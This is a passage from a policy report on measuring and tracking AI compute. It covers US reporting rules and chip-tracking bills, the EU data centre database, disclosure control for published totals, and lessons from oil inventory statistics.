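These rules would have revealed less about capacity than they appear to. The minimum report did not include the number of chips rented or the length of the rental. It left out all American customers, as well as foreign customers who used the chips for experiments or to serve users. The identity records would have covered many more customers, but resellers would have handed them over only if investigators asked.

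DeepSeek's V3 shows how high the threshold was. Training the model took 2.8 million chip-hours, which comes to about 10²⁵ operations even if every chip ran at an H100's full 16-bit speed throughout. If DeepSeek had rented the chips from an American cloud company, the run would have been only about a tenth of the size that required a report.

The rules would therefore not have revealed how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. But cloud companies already have to record each customer's usage for billing. If Commerce had required them to total chip-hours by the customer's home country, it could have replaced King's very wide range with something close to a count, at least for American providers.

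Commerce returned to the problem in November 2026 through export controls. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China. An operator may also need a licence before using its existing chips for such a customer. Licence applications could show officials when existing chips change users, which shipment data don't show. But the applications would cover only these customers and would miss operators that ignore the rule.

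### Chip tracking in 2026

Congress has meanwhile focused on keeping chips from China. The most relevant proposal is the Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved by voice vote in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the vote came a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro smuggling charges.

A version that Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga offered in June shows how tracking could produce a count. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism could be software that checks a chip's location by exchanging signals with a trusted computer, or a regular inventory at the customer's site. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could require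 designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information.

Such a record would be a register of installed chips, more detailed than anything in the 2023 order. It would have no minimum cluster size, so splitting chips among small sites wouldn't hide them. But the amendment would permit, not require, Commerce to keep the record, and it explicitly excludes chips inside the United States. Epoch AI's trade data suggest that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. Even a perfect register would therefore cover only about 28% of the added computing power and would miss the frontier developers' largest American sites.

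The public probably wouldn't see the register either. Huizenga's amendment applies the confidentiality provision of the existing export control law, which generally protects such information from disclosure. It requires unclassified reports to Congress on how well the tracking mechanisms work and what they cost, but it doesn't require a total to be published.

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more information about exports to China. The version Congress received would require a separate licence for each covered export and a certification to Congress at least 30 days before approval, so committees would learn of some planned shipments early. But a licence only permits a shipment, and the buyer may take fewer chips or none. The Act would also produce little data if it worked as intended, because it aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, as Eastland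 reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. In July, both were in a planned amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office, but the Senate had just failed to open debate on that bill. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include them in the final version, and Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the final text keeps the deadlines in Huizenga's amendment, Commerce will have a year to make tracking compulsory, so the requirement may not apply until late 2027.

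The defence bill that the House passed in July also included an AI reporting programme. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes it as a way to track incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department's own systems, so it would provide no data on chips.

Nvidia has begun some tracking without a law requiring it. It announced on 30 November that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which records what chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is under 2% of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. The new requirement should increase coverage, but the data are for the Commerce Department's audits.

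Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. In December they set deadlines for these steps, all by the end of January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is voluntary and does not commit its signatories to disclose chips or capacity, although they include Nvidia, the company that knows most about the world's supply of accelerators.

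State law doesn't fill the gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must report serious incidents, and the larger ones must also publish their safety policies, but none has to report its number of chips or clusters.

### Named clusters or a public total

For officials trying to anticipate a capability jump, the 2023 design would have had one important advantage over a public total, because its reports named companies. One developer's growth barely changes a world total, but a report on its new cluster would have shown the whole increase. Officials could also have asked the cluster's owner who was going to use it, whereas a total wouldn't have identified the owner.

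The reports would still have missed changes that needed no new cluster, such as a shift of chips from serving customers to research. The rule's definition of training included reinforcement learning, so a run above 10²⁶ operations would have required a report, but nothing suggests that the first reasoning models came close to that threshold. The rule would not have covered DeepSeek because it is a Chinese company.

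A public total would be more useful for measuring growth. An official American figure would narrow Epoch AI's wide range for the share of global AI compute in its data centre dataset, and would let outsiders check estimates based on Nvidia's accounts. It would also let them check the government's work, since nobody outside the Commerce Department can tell whether officials read or understood the 2024 survey.

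Adding up the reported clusters wouldn't give a reliable total, however, because sites below the threshold wouldn't be included. Suppose ten sites have 45,000 H100e each, just below the 8-bit threshold, and each adds 10,000. The real increase is 100,000 H100e, but the reported total rises by 550,000 because all ten sites are counted for the first time. As new chips pack more computing power into each building, more sites would cross the threshold and the total would exaggerate growth. Officials could correct for this using the individual reports, but readers would have only the published total.

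A total meant to measure growth would therefore need to include smaller clusters, or at least follow the same owners from quarter to quarter. It would also have to keep each owner's capacity confidential. With at most 15 companies, a few of them far larger than the rest, a company could subtract its own capacity from the total and make a good guess at a rival's.

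## Official surveys that publish only totals

The US Commerce Department surveyed the chip supply chain during the 2021 shortage, and the European Union has run an annual database of data centres since 2024. Both collected figures from companies across an industry and published mostly totals and averages. Neither counted AI accelerators, but they are the best available evidence of what data companies will hand over and how long the results take to be published.

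### The 2021 chip survey

By September 2021, a chip shortage was already forcing carmakers to halt production. In the middle of that month, the US Department of Commerce sought emergency approval for a questionnaire and gave the public two days to comment, according to a notice relayed by the American Economic Association (2021). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) set out the questions on 24 September, with answers due by 8 November.

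The notice asked chipmakers about sales, order backlogs, delivery times and capacity, and how many days' worth of finished, part-finished and incoming products they held. For the products with the largest backlogs, it also asked for the top three customers and each one's share of sales. It asked buyers which chips were hardest to get, how many they wanted over the next six months and how many they expected to receive, and what stocks they held in 2019 and at the time of the notice.

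A similar questionnaire about accelerators would be very useful for early warning. Backlogs show demand before delivery, and a list of top customers could show that one developer was about to receive an unusual number of chips.

But the largest chipmakers refused to name their customers. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, promised not to leak sensitive information about them, according to ITPro's *TSMC vows not to share sensitive customer data following US request*. Samsung left customer information out of its response, citing its contracts, BNN Bloomberg reported. SK Hynix responded after talks with Commerce, in a way it considered consistent with keeping its clients' trust.

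The notice had promised to protect confidential information if companies marked it and also supplied a public version, but concerns remained. Competition Policy International relayed a Reuters report of fears that a leak would undermine competition, and The Japan Times (2021) described concern in China that Washington could use the answers to sanction Chinese firms.

The survey was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned, according to RPN Radio, that the White House might invoke the Defense Production Act, the law behind the compulsory AI survey of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Government Survey* reports 164 responses, including nearly all the major producers. The threat may have helped the response rate, but it didn't get Commerce the customer names.

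The U.S. Department of Commerce published its findings on 25 January 2022 (*Commerce Dept survey uncovers ‘alarming’ chip shortages in the US*, 2022). *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that buyers' median inventory fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021. At that level, a two- or three-week factory closure abroad could stop production in the United States. Median demand was up to 17% above its 2019 level, and the main bottleneck was wafer production capacity.

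The inventory figure covers only the chips that buyers had named as the hardest to get. It is based on 25 buyers, according to Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*, and 160 components, according to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*. Stocks of the scarcest chips of 2021 would almost certainly show a steep fall since 2019, even if stocks of most other chips held up. So the figure is good evidence of a severe shortage in some chips, but it doesn't show the state of the whole market. The worst shortages were in older logic chips, analog chips and optical sensors, which have little to do with AI.

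The results also came too late to be a warning, four months after Commerce sent its questions and 11 weeks after the deadline for answers. By then, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, carmakers had built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected. Commerce had no earlier survey to compare with and relied on buyers' own figures for 2019. If it had asked the same buyers every quarter since 2019, it might have seen their chip inventories shrinking well before factories stopped.

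Respondents expected the shortage to last at least another six months. That was a fair forecast for car chips, but a single total for all semiconductors would have combined them with products such as Nvidia's gaming chips, whose sales fell that year.

Governments have also tried alert systems that look for disruptions instead of counting chips. During the pandemic, the US Commerce and State Departments and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention watched for COVID-19 closures at important chip factories around the world. The EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, requires the European Commission to map the supply chain and choose early warning indicators, while national authorities watch for shortages and pass on alerts. The Commission can compel companies to answer questions only after EU governments have declared a crisis.

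The European system does not appear to have produced any regular public figures on chip stocks or shipments. It was tested in October 2025, when China blocked exports from a factory belonging to Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips used in cars. Carmakers warned that they might have to stop production within weeks, but the EU did not declare a crisis. The cause was a political dispute over control of the company, which inventory data would not have predicted. Officials could have judged from low inventories how badly such a dispute would hurt, which is roughly the most that stock data can offer when something other than low stocks causes a shortage.

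### Europe's data centre database

The EU's data centre database is closer to what a compute-tracking scheme would need, because reporting is compulsory and annual. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive established it, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. Operators must report every data centre whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That is enough for about 240 Blackwell chips, or 600 H100e, so the database should cover sites far too small for the American order of 2023 or for Epoch AI's satellite images. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

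The first reports covered 2023 and were due by 15 September 2024. Since then, operators have had to report on each calendar year by 15 May of the next. They must give each site's location, owner, floor area, power capacity, and energy and water use, as well as details such as refrigerants and waste heat temperature. They also report storage capacity, data traffic and server capacity.

None of this is a count of accelerators. Operators work out server capacity from SERT, a standard efficiency test that rates a server mainly by its ordinary processors, and the regulation lets them look up scores by processor part number. A machine with eight GPUs could therefore score much the same as one with none. Operators only have to include servers installed since the regulation took effect, which was on 6 June 2024 according to EUDCA, the industry's European association. The public wouldn't see the scores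 even if they did cover GPUs, because the Commission doesn't include server capacity in the totals it publishes.

That list consists of the number of data centres, their distribution by size, their total power capacity, energy use and water use, and averages of four efficiency ratios. The Commission publishes these figures for each country and for the EU as a whole. The largest size class covers everything above 10 megawatts, so a gigawatt campus would be in the same class as an 11-megawatt site.

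Power capacity is the most useful of these figures, but the reporting rules require a weighted average if a site grows during the year. The operator of a site that ran at 100 megawatts until the end of November and at 200 megawatts in December would report about 108 megawatts. Most of the doubling would appear only in the following year's return.

### Who answered, and how well

Compliance in the first round was poor. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres reported, or 35%. The true response rate is uncertain because the estimate includes sites below the reporting threshold, and 101 of the 770 were also below it. Only 55 of the reporting sites exceeded 10 megawatts.

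Coverage varied widely between countries. Germany accounted for 335 of the reports, equal to 73% of its estimated data centres. Ireland, which hosts many of the American cloud companies' European sites, had 18 reports from 123 data centres. Six countries had no usable data, including Estonia, which disclosed ranges instead of exact figures, so the analysts couldn't add them to the totals. According to the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*, there was no known penalty for failing to report.

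Many operators also lacked the information. Companies that rent out space and power often don't know what their customers have installed, and contracts may forbid them to disclose it. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* also reports that some sites listed more energy for their computers than for the whole building, which is impossible.

The averages contain a similar warning sign. The average site reported 17.1 megawatts of computing equipment, but its computers used 15.5 million kilowatt-hours in the year. That is a constant draw of

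15,457,020 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1,760 kW

or about 10% of the reported capacity. The medians are more believable, at 1.3 megawatts of equipment and a draw of about half that. Probably a few operators entered watts as kilowatts or made some other mistake with units, and those entries swamped the average. A median can survive a few such mistakes, but a total can't, and a total is what anyone measuring growth would want.

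The second round went no better, and the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes it as compromised by worries about confidentiality. Those worries may have arisen partly because the Netherlands made its data public. EU rules require officials to keep each site's data secret, but the Dutch had passed a law making the returns public and posted all their 2024 forms, as the Uptime Institute (2025) pointed out in comments on the scheme.

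Operators have little reason to expect more secrecy in future. According to Mondaq's *Data Centres*, the Commission published a rating scheme in autumn 2026 that will give every data centre above the threshold a public label by 15 August 2027. The European Parliament and governments were still able to object. The labels cover efficiency and energy sources rather than chip numbers, but they would show outsiders which sites exist and have reported.

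The database is far too slow to serve as an early warning. The 2024 results were published by 9 September 2026, more than two years after the middle of 2024. Officials see the individual returns sooner, but still an average of ten and a half months after a change. On the first section's illustrative schedule, a model trained on the new chips would have been finished more than three months before officials received the returns. Europe is also a poor place to look for a jump, since Epoch AI estimates that only about 18% of the AI compute added since 2022 is outside the United States and China.

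### American construction and energy statistics

The United States has a faster official series. The Census Bureau publishes monthly figures for spending on data centre construction, with a lag of about a month. This is quick enough for a warning, because construction starts long before chips arrive, as it did at Abilene.

But the series counts spending on buildings, not on the servers inside them. In mid-2025 it showed about $40 billion a year, while the 14 largest operators were spending a little under $450 billion a year on all their long-lived assets. Some of that money was spent abroad or on other things, but most of the difference is equipment. Spending on a building also falls as builders finish it, which is when the chips go in. A fall in the series could therefore mean that developers had lost interest or that a lot of new computing power was about to start running.

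Federal energy statistics are weaker because the government has long lacked a regular survey of data centres. When the Energy Information Administration piloted one, it had trouble finding data centres and getting answers. The usual substitute is a model from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In December 2024 the laboratory estimated that American data centres had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It based this figure largely on estimates of server shipments, so the figure can't serve as an independent check on those estimates. The figure was also about a year and a half old when it was published.

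### When a total gives a company away

Even if a statistical office collected accelerator shipments each quarter, it would have to decide whether it could publish the total, because a company could subtract its own figure and learn something about its rivals. Rules against this are called disclosure control, and a common one is the p-percent rule.

Call the largest company's figure x₁, the second-largest x₂, and the sum of all the others R. The second-largest company can calculate

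total − x₂ = x₁ + R

This overestimates the largest company's figure by exactly R. If R is small, the estimate is close. The office therefore withholds the total when

R < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

The office chooses p and usually keeps it secret. A higher p gives companies more protection and readers fewer figures.

Epoch AI's estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025, charted by the data graphics site Voronoi, make a realistic test. *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026) gives the exact Nvidia figure, 2,957,362 H100e.

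| Designer | Shipments, Q4 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,957,000 |
| Google | 976,000 |
| AMD | 226,000 |
| Amazon | 221,000 |
| Huawei | 132,000 |
| Total | 4,512,000 |

Google would subtract its own 976,000 from the total and estimate Nvidia's figure at 3,536,000. That estimate would be too high by the other three's combined 579,000, or 19.6% of Nvidia's true figure. At p = 10, the other three need to total at least 296,000, so the office can publish. At p = 20 they need 591,000, about 12,000 H100e more than they have, so the office must withhold the total.

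That thin margin is well within the error of the data. Epoch AI's January 2026 table listed Amazon at about 388,000 for that quarter. With that figure, the others come to 25% of Nvidia's and the total is publishable at p = 20, but with the corrected Amazon figure it isn't. A real survey would also include the smaller designers that Epoch AI leaves out, and they would need to add only 0.3% to the total to make it publishable again. A survey limited to American designers would exclude Huawei, and the others would fall to 15% of Nvidia's figure.

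Breaking the total down by type of chip would reveal more about individual companies. Nvidia and AMD are the two GPU makers in the table, so if the office published a figure for GPUs, AMD could subtract its own sales and find Nvidia's exactly. The office would have to withhold that figure. It would also have to withhold the figure for the other three designers, because anyone could subtract it from the overall total to get the GPU figure. Yet an analyst would need this breakdown to notice a change of generation.

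The rule assumes that rivals can rely only on subtraction, but here they also have public accounts. Epoch AI used these to estimate Nvidia's computing power, and its estimate was only about 7% too low. Google would therefore learn very little from an estimate that is 19.6% too high.

Google has more to lose from a published total, because it reports no chip sales. If Nvidia subtracted only its own figure from it, it would overestimate Google's shipments by 59%. If Nvidia also subtracted outside estimates of the other three companies' shipments, and those estimates were 20% too low, it could get within 12% of Google's true figure. A standard p-percent test, applied to the largest company, wouldn't detect this risk.

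The result depends heavily on which companies the office adds up. Chip design is very concentrated, but chip use is less so. Suppose the office added up the compute used by the five frontier developers at the end of 2025, and Google subtracted its own compute from the total to estimate OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e and the three smallest developers had 2.81 million between them, so Google's estimate would be 161% too high. The office could therefore publish this total at any plausible p.

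The total for the five developers would also be a much better signal. If OpenAI doubled its compute, that total would rise by 28%, compared with about 9% for all the chips sold worldwide by then. The main risk is that rivals could use quarterly changes to infer one developer's growth. If they knew that only OpenAI had opened a large site that quarter, they could attribute most of an unusual rise to OpenAI. The office would therefore have to test the changes as well as the totals.

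### What each remedy costs

An office that fails the test can still publish something in several ways. The simplest is to wait until the figures have lost their commercial value. Delay doesn't change the subtraction, and it is the worst option when the total is meant to serve as an early warning. In the first section's example, an extra quarter's delay would cut the lead time from three and a half months to two weeks. With an extra year's delay, the total would appear more than eight months after the developer had finished the model.

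Rounding loses less accuracy when the total only narrowly fails the test. The fourth-quarter total is 4.5 million to the nearest 100,000. Google would know only that the true total was below 4.55 million, so its upper estimate for Nvidia would be 3.57 million, or 21% too high. That is enough to pass at p = 20, and the published figure is wrong by less than 1%. The rounding would have had to be coarser if the true total had fallen less favorably within the rounding range.

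Coarse rounding can hide a jump in shipments. At the recent trend of about 26% a quarter, shipments would have grown from about 3.6 million in the previous quarter to about 4.5 million. Rounding to the nearest million, the office would publish 4 million and then 5 million. It would have published the same two numbers if shipments had instead jumped by 50%, to 5.4 million.

Merging works by making R larger, so the office has to add companies other than the two largest. Combining two quarters delays publication without helping, because the ratio of R to x₁ stays the same if the designers' shares do. Adding the missing accelerator designers would help and also improve the data. Adding ordinary processors, phones or whole servers would protect Nvidia far better, but it would hide a jump in accelerators, as happens in TSMC's monthly revenue.

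Ranges are hard to add up, as with Estonia's returns. For a warning system, though, the office could publish a range for growth instead of the level. It might announce only whether shipments had grown by less than 20%, by 20% to 35%, or by more than 35%. Google couldn't subtract its own shipments from that, and an ordinary quarter would still look different from a 50% jump. But outside analysts couldn't fit their own trend or tell whether growth of 36% was a real break or a small error near the boundary.

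Encryption protects against a different risk, that officials might leak or misuse individual returns. In one method, each company splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to it and sends each piece to a separate office. Nvidia could split 2.96 million into 7.10, −9.35 and 5.21 million. Each office adds up the pieces it receives, and the offices combine their three sums to get the total. No office learns any company's figure unless all three collude.

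This might have reassured the chipmakers in 2021, and for a few dozen companies it needn't take noticeably longer than ordinary addition. But Google would see the same total and could do the same subtraction, so this would have to be combined with another remedy. For example, the offices could calculate the growth rate in encrypted form and reveal only which of the three ranges it fell in.

In an encrypted survey, officials could no longer look at a strange return and call the company. They could add automatic checks, such as rejecting any return that reports more energy use for a site's computers than for the whole building, but they would have to think of each mistake in advance. The European returns contained errors large enough to distort an average across hundreds of sites. In an encrypted survey of five developers, one company entering watts as kilowatts would be enough to trigger a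 false warning, and nobody could see which company it was.

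## Oil and metal stocks

Oil traders have had weekly data from a compulsory survey since 1979, and people tracking AI chips still have no equivalent. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a statistical agency within the Department of Energy, publishes the oil data in its Weekly Petroleum Status Report, which covers stocks of crude oil and fuels, imports, and refinery activity.

### The weekly oil report

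According to EIA's *Supporting Statement for Petroleum Supply Reporting System* (2026), each reporting week ends at 7 a.m. on Friday, companies must file by 5 p.m. on Monday, and the main tables come out at 10:30 a.m. on Wednesday. The petroleum stock figures are therefore about five days old when published. By comparison, Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of chip sales came out four and a half months after the middle of the last quarter it covered.

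The weekly surveys go to refineries, pipelines, crude storage sites, importers, fuel terminals, gas-processing plants and ethanol plants. The EIA can fine companies that don't respond or that report false figures. In 2024, about 98% of the crude storage operators in the sample responded, according to the EIA, as did nearly every refinery. By comparison, 35% of data centres reported in the first round of Europe's database, which had no known penalty for not reporting.

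The EIA saves time by asking only the larger companies. EIA (2022) puts the weekly sample at about 1,200 respondents, out of more than 3,000 that report monthly. Statisticians rank companies by volume and add them from the top until the sample covers about 90% of the total for each product and region. They then scale up the answers:

weekly total = sample's stocks this week × (all stocks in the latest monthly survey ÷ sample's stocks in that survey)

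Suppose the latest monthly survey found 420 million barrels of crude, of which the sampled companies held 382 million. If those companies now report 376 million, the estimate is

376 × (420 ÷ 382) ≈ 413 million barrels

This estimate assumes that small companies' stocks move in step with those of large ones. If the small companies have cut their stocks from 38 million barrels to 30 million, the true total is 406 million, and total stocks have fallen by 14 million barrels, about twice as much as the estimate implies.

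This kind of sample works best when a few companies account for most of the total, as they do in AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia, Google and AMD supplied 92% of the computing power shipped by the five designers it lists. A weekly survey of only those three companies would reach the EIA's coverage. On the first section's illustrative schedule, the survey would lengthen the warning from three and a half months to more than six and a half.

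Confidentiality would be harder to protect for chip designers than for oil companies. The EIA keeps most companies' returns from the public, though other federal agencies and congressional committees can obtain them. But it applies no disclosure control to the totals, and it accepts that a knowledgeable reader may sometimes be able to estimate one company's figure. Oil companies have reported on these terms for decades, but chip designers would give up much more confidentiality because there would be only three respondents.

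The EIA's 17 petroleum surveys, including the monthly and annual ones, cost the government about $5 million a year and take companies about 176,000 hours. Expense and reporting time would therefore not be an obstacle to similar surveys of AI chips and cloud capacity.

The monthly survey covers every eligible company and comes out two months later. The EIA considers it definitive, but generally doesn't revise the old weekly figures to match. Sweetcrude Reports says that for one May, the monthly data showed American oil demand at 20.8 million barrels a day, 800,000 more than the weekly estimates. Traders had read the weekly figures as a sign that electric cars and more efficient engines were cutting petrol use, but the monthly data showed petrol use above its 2019 level.

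Stock figures probably contain smaller errors than demand figures. The EIA surveys stocks directly, but it calculates demand as production plus imports, minus exports and any increase in stocks, so an error in any of these also affects the demand figure. For crude oil, the EIA also publishes an "adjustment", the amount needed to make supply and use balance, so readers can see how far the figures disagree.

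Chip analysts could do the same by subtracting the chips they can locate from the chips sold. The remainder would be large, because Epoch AI's list of data centres covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute.

### What a surprise does to the price

One way to tell whether data on oil stocks contain useful news is to watch the oil price when the data come out. Halova, Kurov and Kucher (2013), in *Noisy Inventory Announcements and Energy Prices*, did this for 435 weekly releases between July 2003 and June 2012. They measured the change in the price of crude oil futures (contracts for later delivery) from five minutes before each release to ten minutes after.

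Traders already expect some change in stocks, so only the surprise should move the price. The researchers defined the surprise as the actual change minus the median analyst forecast, as a percentage of total stocks. In an ordinary regression, stocks 1% higher than expected lowered the crude price by about 0.5%.

That figure is too low because the surprise is badly measured. Some analysts' forecasts are out of date by the time of the release, and the EIA's own number comes from a sample. With a single surprise, random error of this kind shrinks the estimated response:

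estimated response = true response × variance of true surprise ÷ (variance of true surprise + variance of error)

To correct for this, Halova and colleagues compared release days with the same 15 minutes on the day before. They assumed that all the extra price movement on release days came from the stock news. In the simplest version of the method, the corrected response is

(variance of price changes on release days − variance on the days before) ÷ covariance of price changes and measured surprises

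The numerator of this fraction equals the squared response times the variance of the true surprise, and the denominator equals the response times the same variance. Dividing them gives the response, unaffected by the measurement error.

After correction, a 1% surprise lowered the price of crude oil by about 1.06%, twice the ordinary estimate. At $80 a barrel, that is about 85 cents instead of 40. Error made up about 59% of the variation in the measured surprises. The correction may be too large, because the weekly report contains other news that can move prices in the same few minutes.

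Geman and Li, in *An analysis of intraday market response to crude oil inventory shocks*, found that a surprise in the inventory figures affects trading for about 25 minutes. Traders evidently think the figures are informative, and they have had hundreds of chances to learn what a surprise means. Analysts of AI chips have had only two or three possible capability jumps to learn from since 2022, and they have no weekly forecasts to compare the data with.

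### Why low stocks allow price spikes

Economists explain the link between stocks and prices with the theory of storage. Nicholas Kaldor introduced one of its main ideas, the convenience yield, in 1939. The convenience yield is the benefit of holding a physical good rather than a futures contract for it. A refinery with oil in its tanks, for example, can keep running when a tanker is late.

Holbrook Working studied wheat and asked why anyone would store it when the price for later delivery was below the current price, so that storage seemed certain to lose money. Working found that this happened when wheat was scarce, and reasoned that merchants and millers kept some anyway because running out would disrupt their business. In 1958 Michael Brennan treated storage as a service with its own supply and demand, and included the risk that the price of the stored good might fall. The theory links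 the futures price to the spot price, which is the price for immediate delivery:

futures price = spot price + interest + storage cost − convenience yield

Interest, storage cost and convenience yield are totals for the period until delivery. The convenience yield is small when stocks are ample, because one more barrel adds little protection against a shortage, and it rises steeply as stocks run out.

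A hypothetical oil market uses 100 barrels a day. Interest and storage cost $1 a barrel per month, and oil for delivery next month costs $100 a barrel. Users are slow to adjust, so a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by only 1%. Then an accident reduces supply to 95 barrels a day for a month.

If the tanks are full, their owners sell five barrels a day from stock. The spot price stays near $99, and the convenience yield is about zero. If the tanks are empty, consumption has to fall by 5%, which takes a price rise of about 50%, to roughly $150. Next month's price is still about $100 because everyone expects supply to recover. The convenience yield is then

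$150 + $1 − $100 = $51

The effect of the same accident therefore depends heavily on the level of stocks. Spot prices can also rise much further above futures prices than they can fall below them. If next month's oil cost over $1 more than today's, traders could buy oil now, store it and sell it forward at a profit. But they can't use next month's oil today, so no similar trade limits how far the spot price can rise.

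A low stock figure is thus a warning of vulnerability. Readers can use it to judge how much damage an accident would do, but not to predict one.

### Stocks built up before a shortage

High stocks can also be a warning, because people who expect a shortage buy ahead of it. Lutz Kilian and Daniel Murphy built a model of the world oil market around this idea in *The Role of Inventories and Speculative Trading in the Global Market for Crude Oil* (2014). The model uses monthly data from 1973 to 2009 on world economic activity and on oil production, prices and stocks.

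The model distinguishes causes by how prices and stocks move together. If production fails unexpectedly, the price rises while holders draw down their stocks. If holders begin to expect a shortage, they buy more oil to store, so both the price and stocks rise. Rising stocks and a falling price suggest a glut.

Kilian and Murphy found that buying for storage helped raise oil prices in 1979, after the Iranian revolution, and in 1990, around Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. They attributed the long price rise from 2003 to mid-2008 mainly to growing consumption, not to buying for storage. They worked in hindsight with data for the whole period, so their findings don't establish that an observer could have recognized the signal in time. They also had no direct figure for world crude stocks, so they estimated one by multiplying American crude stocks by the ratio of all petroleum stocks in the OECD, a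 group of mostly rich countries, to those in the United States.

### The missing barrels

People have argued about world oil figures since the late 1990s. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that the world produced 75.3 million barrels a day in 1998 and used 73.7 million, so stocks should have grown by 1.6 million barrels a day. Yet recorded stocks in OECD countries grew by only 0.4 million a day, and oil at sea hardly changed. The remaining 1.2 million a day, or 438 million barrels over the year, became known as the missing barrels.

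Critics accused the IEA of overestimating supply and underestimating demand, according to the Reuters analyst John Kemp. In their view, this made a glut look worse than it was and pushed prices down. A US senator asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's auditing agency was then named, to investigate.

GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1999) found two explanations for the gap but could not determine how much each contributed. Some of the oil probably existed but was stored where nobody counted it, such as in tanks outside the OECD or at small independent sites within it. Traders had good reason to store oil, because for much of 1998 it cost more for later delivery than for immediate delivery. The rest could have been error. Overstating supply by 0.8% and understating demand by 0.8% would create the whole gap.

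GAO also found that the gap between supply and demand had failed to match the recorded change in stocks in 24 of the previous 26 years. In 14 of those years there were missing barrels, meaning that supply exceeded demand by more than recorded stocks had grown. In the other ten, the discrepancy was in the opposite direction. Small percentage errors in flows as large as supply and demand can easily exceed the change in stocks that analysts want to measure.

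In 2001 six international organisations, including the IEA and the oil exporters' group OPEC, responded to energy ministers' call for better data. IEA's *Joint Organisations Data Initiative* describes the resulting JODI database, which is free, monthly and covers oil and gas production, consumption, trade and stocks. JODI's *Participating Economies* lists 114 countries and economies that have taken part, and puts the coverage at more than 90% of world oil supply and demand.

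Many participants file late or incomplete data. In its assessment for the second half of 2025, JODI rated 39% of participants good on timeliness and 44% good on completeness. For most countries, a good timeliness rating means filing within two months of the end of each month. China didn't earn a good rating in any category, and Iran, Qatar, Oman and the United Arab Emirates had filed nothing for at least a year.

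Some governments send JODI nothing until they have every figure. A chip registry could avoid this delay by accepting partial returns, which JODI encourages countries to send. But after 25 years, and with the support of most oil-producing and oil-consuming countries, JODI still lacks reliable data from some of the most important ones. An international registry of AI chips would need figures from China too.

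### Measuring China's oil from outside

China doesn't disclose how much oil enters or leaves its stocks, so analysts estimate it by subtraction. Russell (2026), in *China Taps Crude Inventories ... Again*, did this for August 2026:

8.93 million (imports) + 4.34 million (production) − 13.91 million (refined) = −0.64 million barrels a day

China therefore seems to have drawn about 640,000 barrels a day from stocks. The estimate appeared in mid-September, only two weeks after the month ended. But a 1% error in the refinery figure would change the estimate by more than a fifth. Baird Maritime's *China boosted crude stockpiles at start of 2026* notes that some oil goes to plants missing from the official data, so part of any apparent surplus is probably never stored.

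Satellites provide an independent check. Many large crude tanks have a roof that floats on the oil, so its height shows how full the tank is. Radar can measure that height even through cloud, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Satellite-based radar assesses CNPC management of crude pipelines* explains, but it doesn't work on fixed-roof tanks or underground storage. Ursa Space, which sells such estimates, covers more than 4,000 floating-roof tanks in China with a combined capacity of 1.9 billion barrels.

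Satellite estimates can be fast and detailed. Kayrros' *What to make of China’s crude oil stock plunge in January?* reports that China's above-ground stocks fell by more than 60 million barrels between 9 January and 8 February 2025. The fall began around the time the United States imposed new sanctions on Russian energy. Monthly national data would have shown the timing less precisely, because the fall began and ended mid-month.

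The two methods can disagree badly, however. The National reported an earlier case in which Ursa's data implied that China's stocks had grown by 360,000 barrels a day over five months, while government figures implied about 1 million. A bank concluded that China was consuming more oil than the official data showed. Some of the oil may instead have gone into storage that the satellites couldn't measure.

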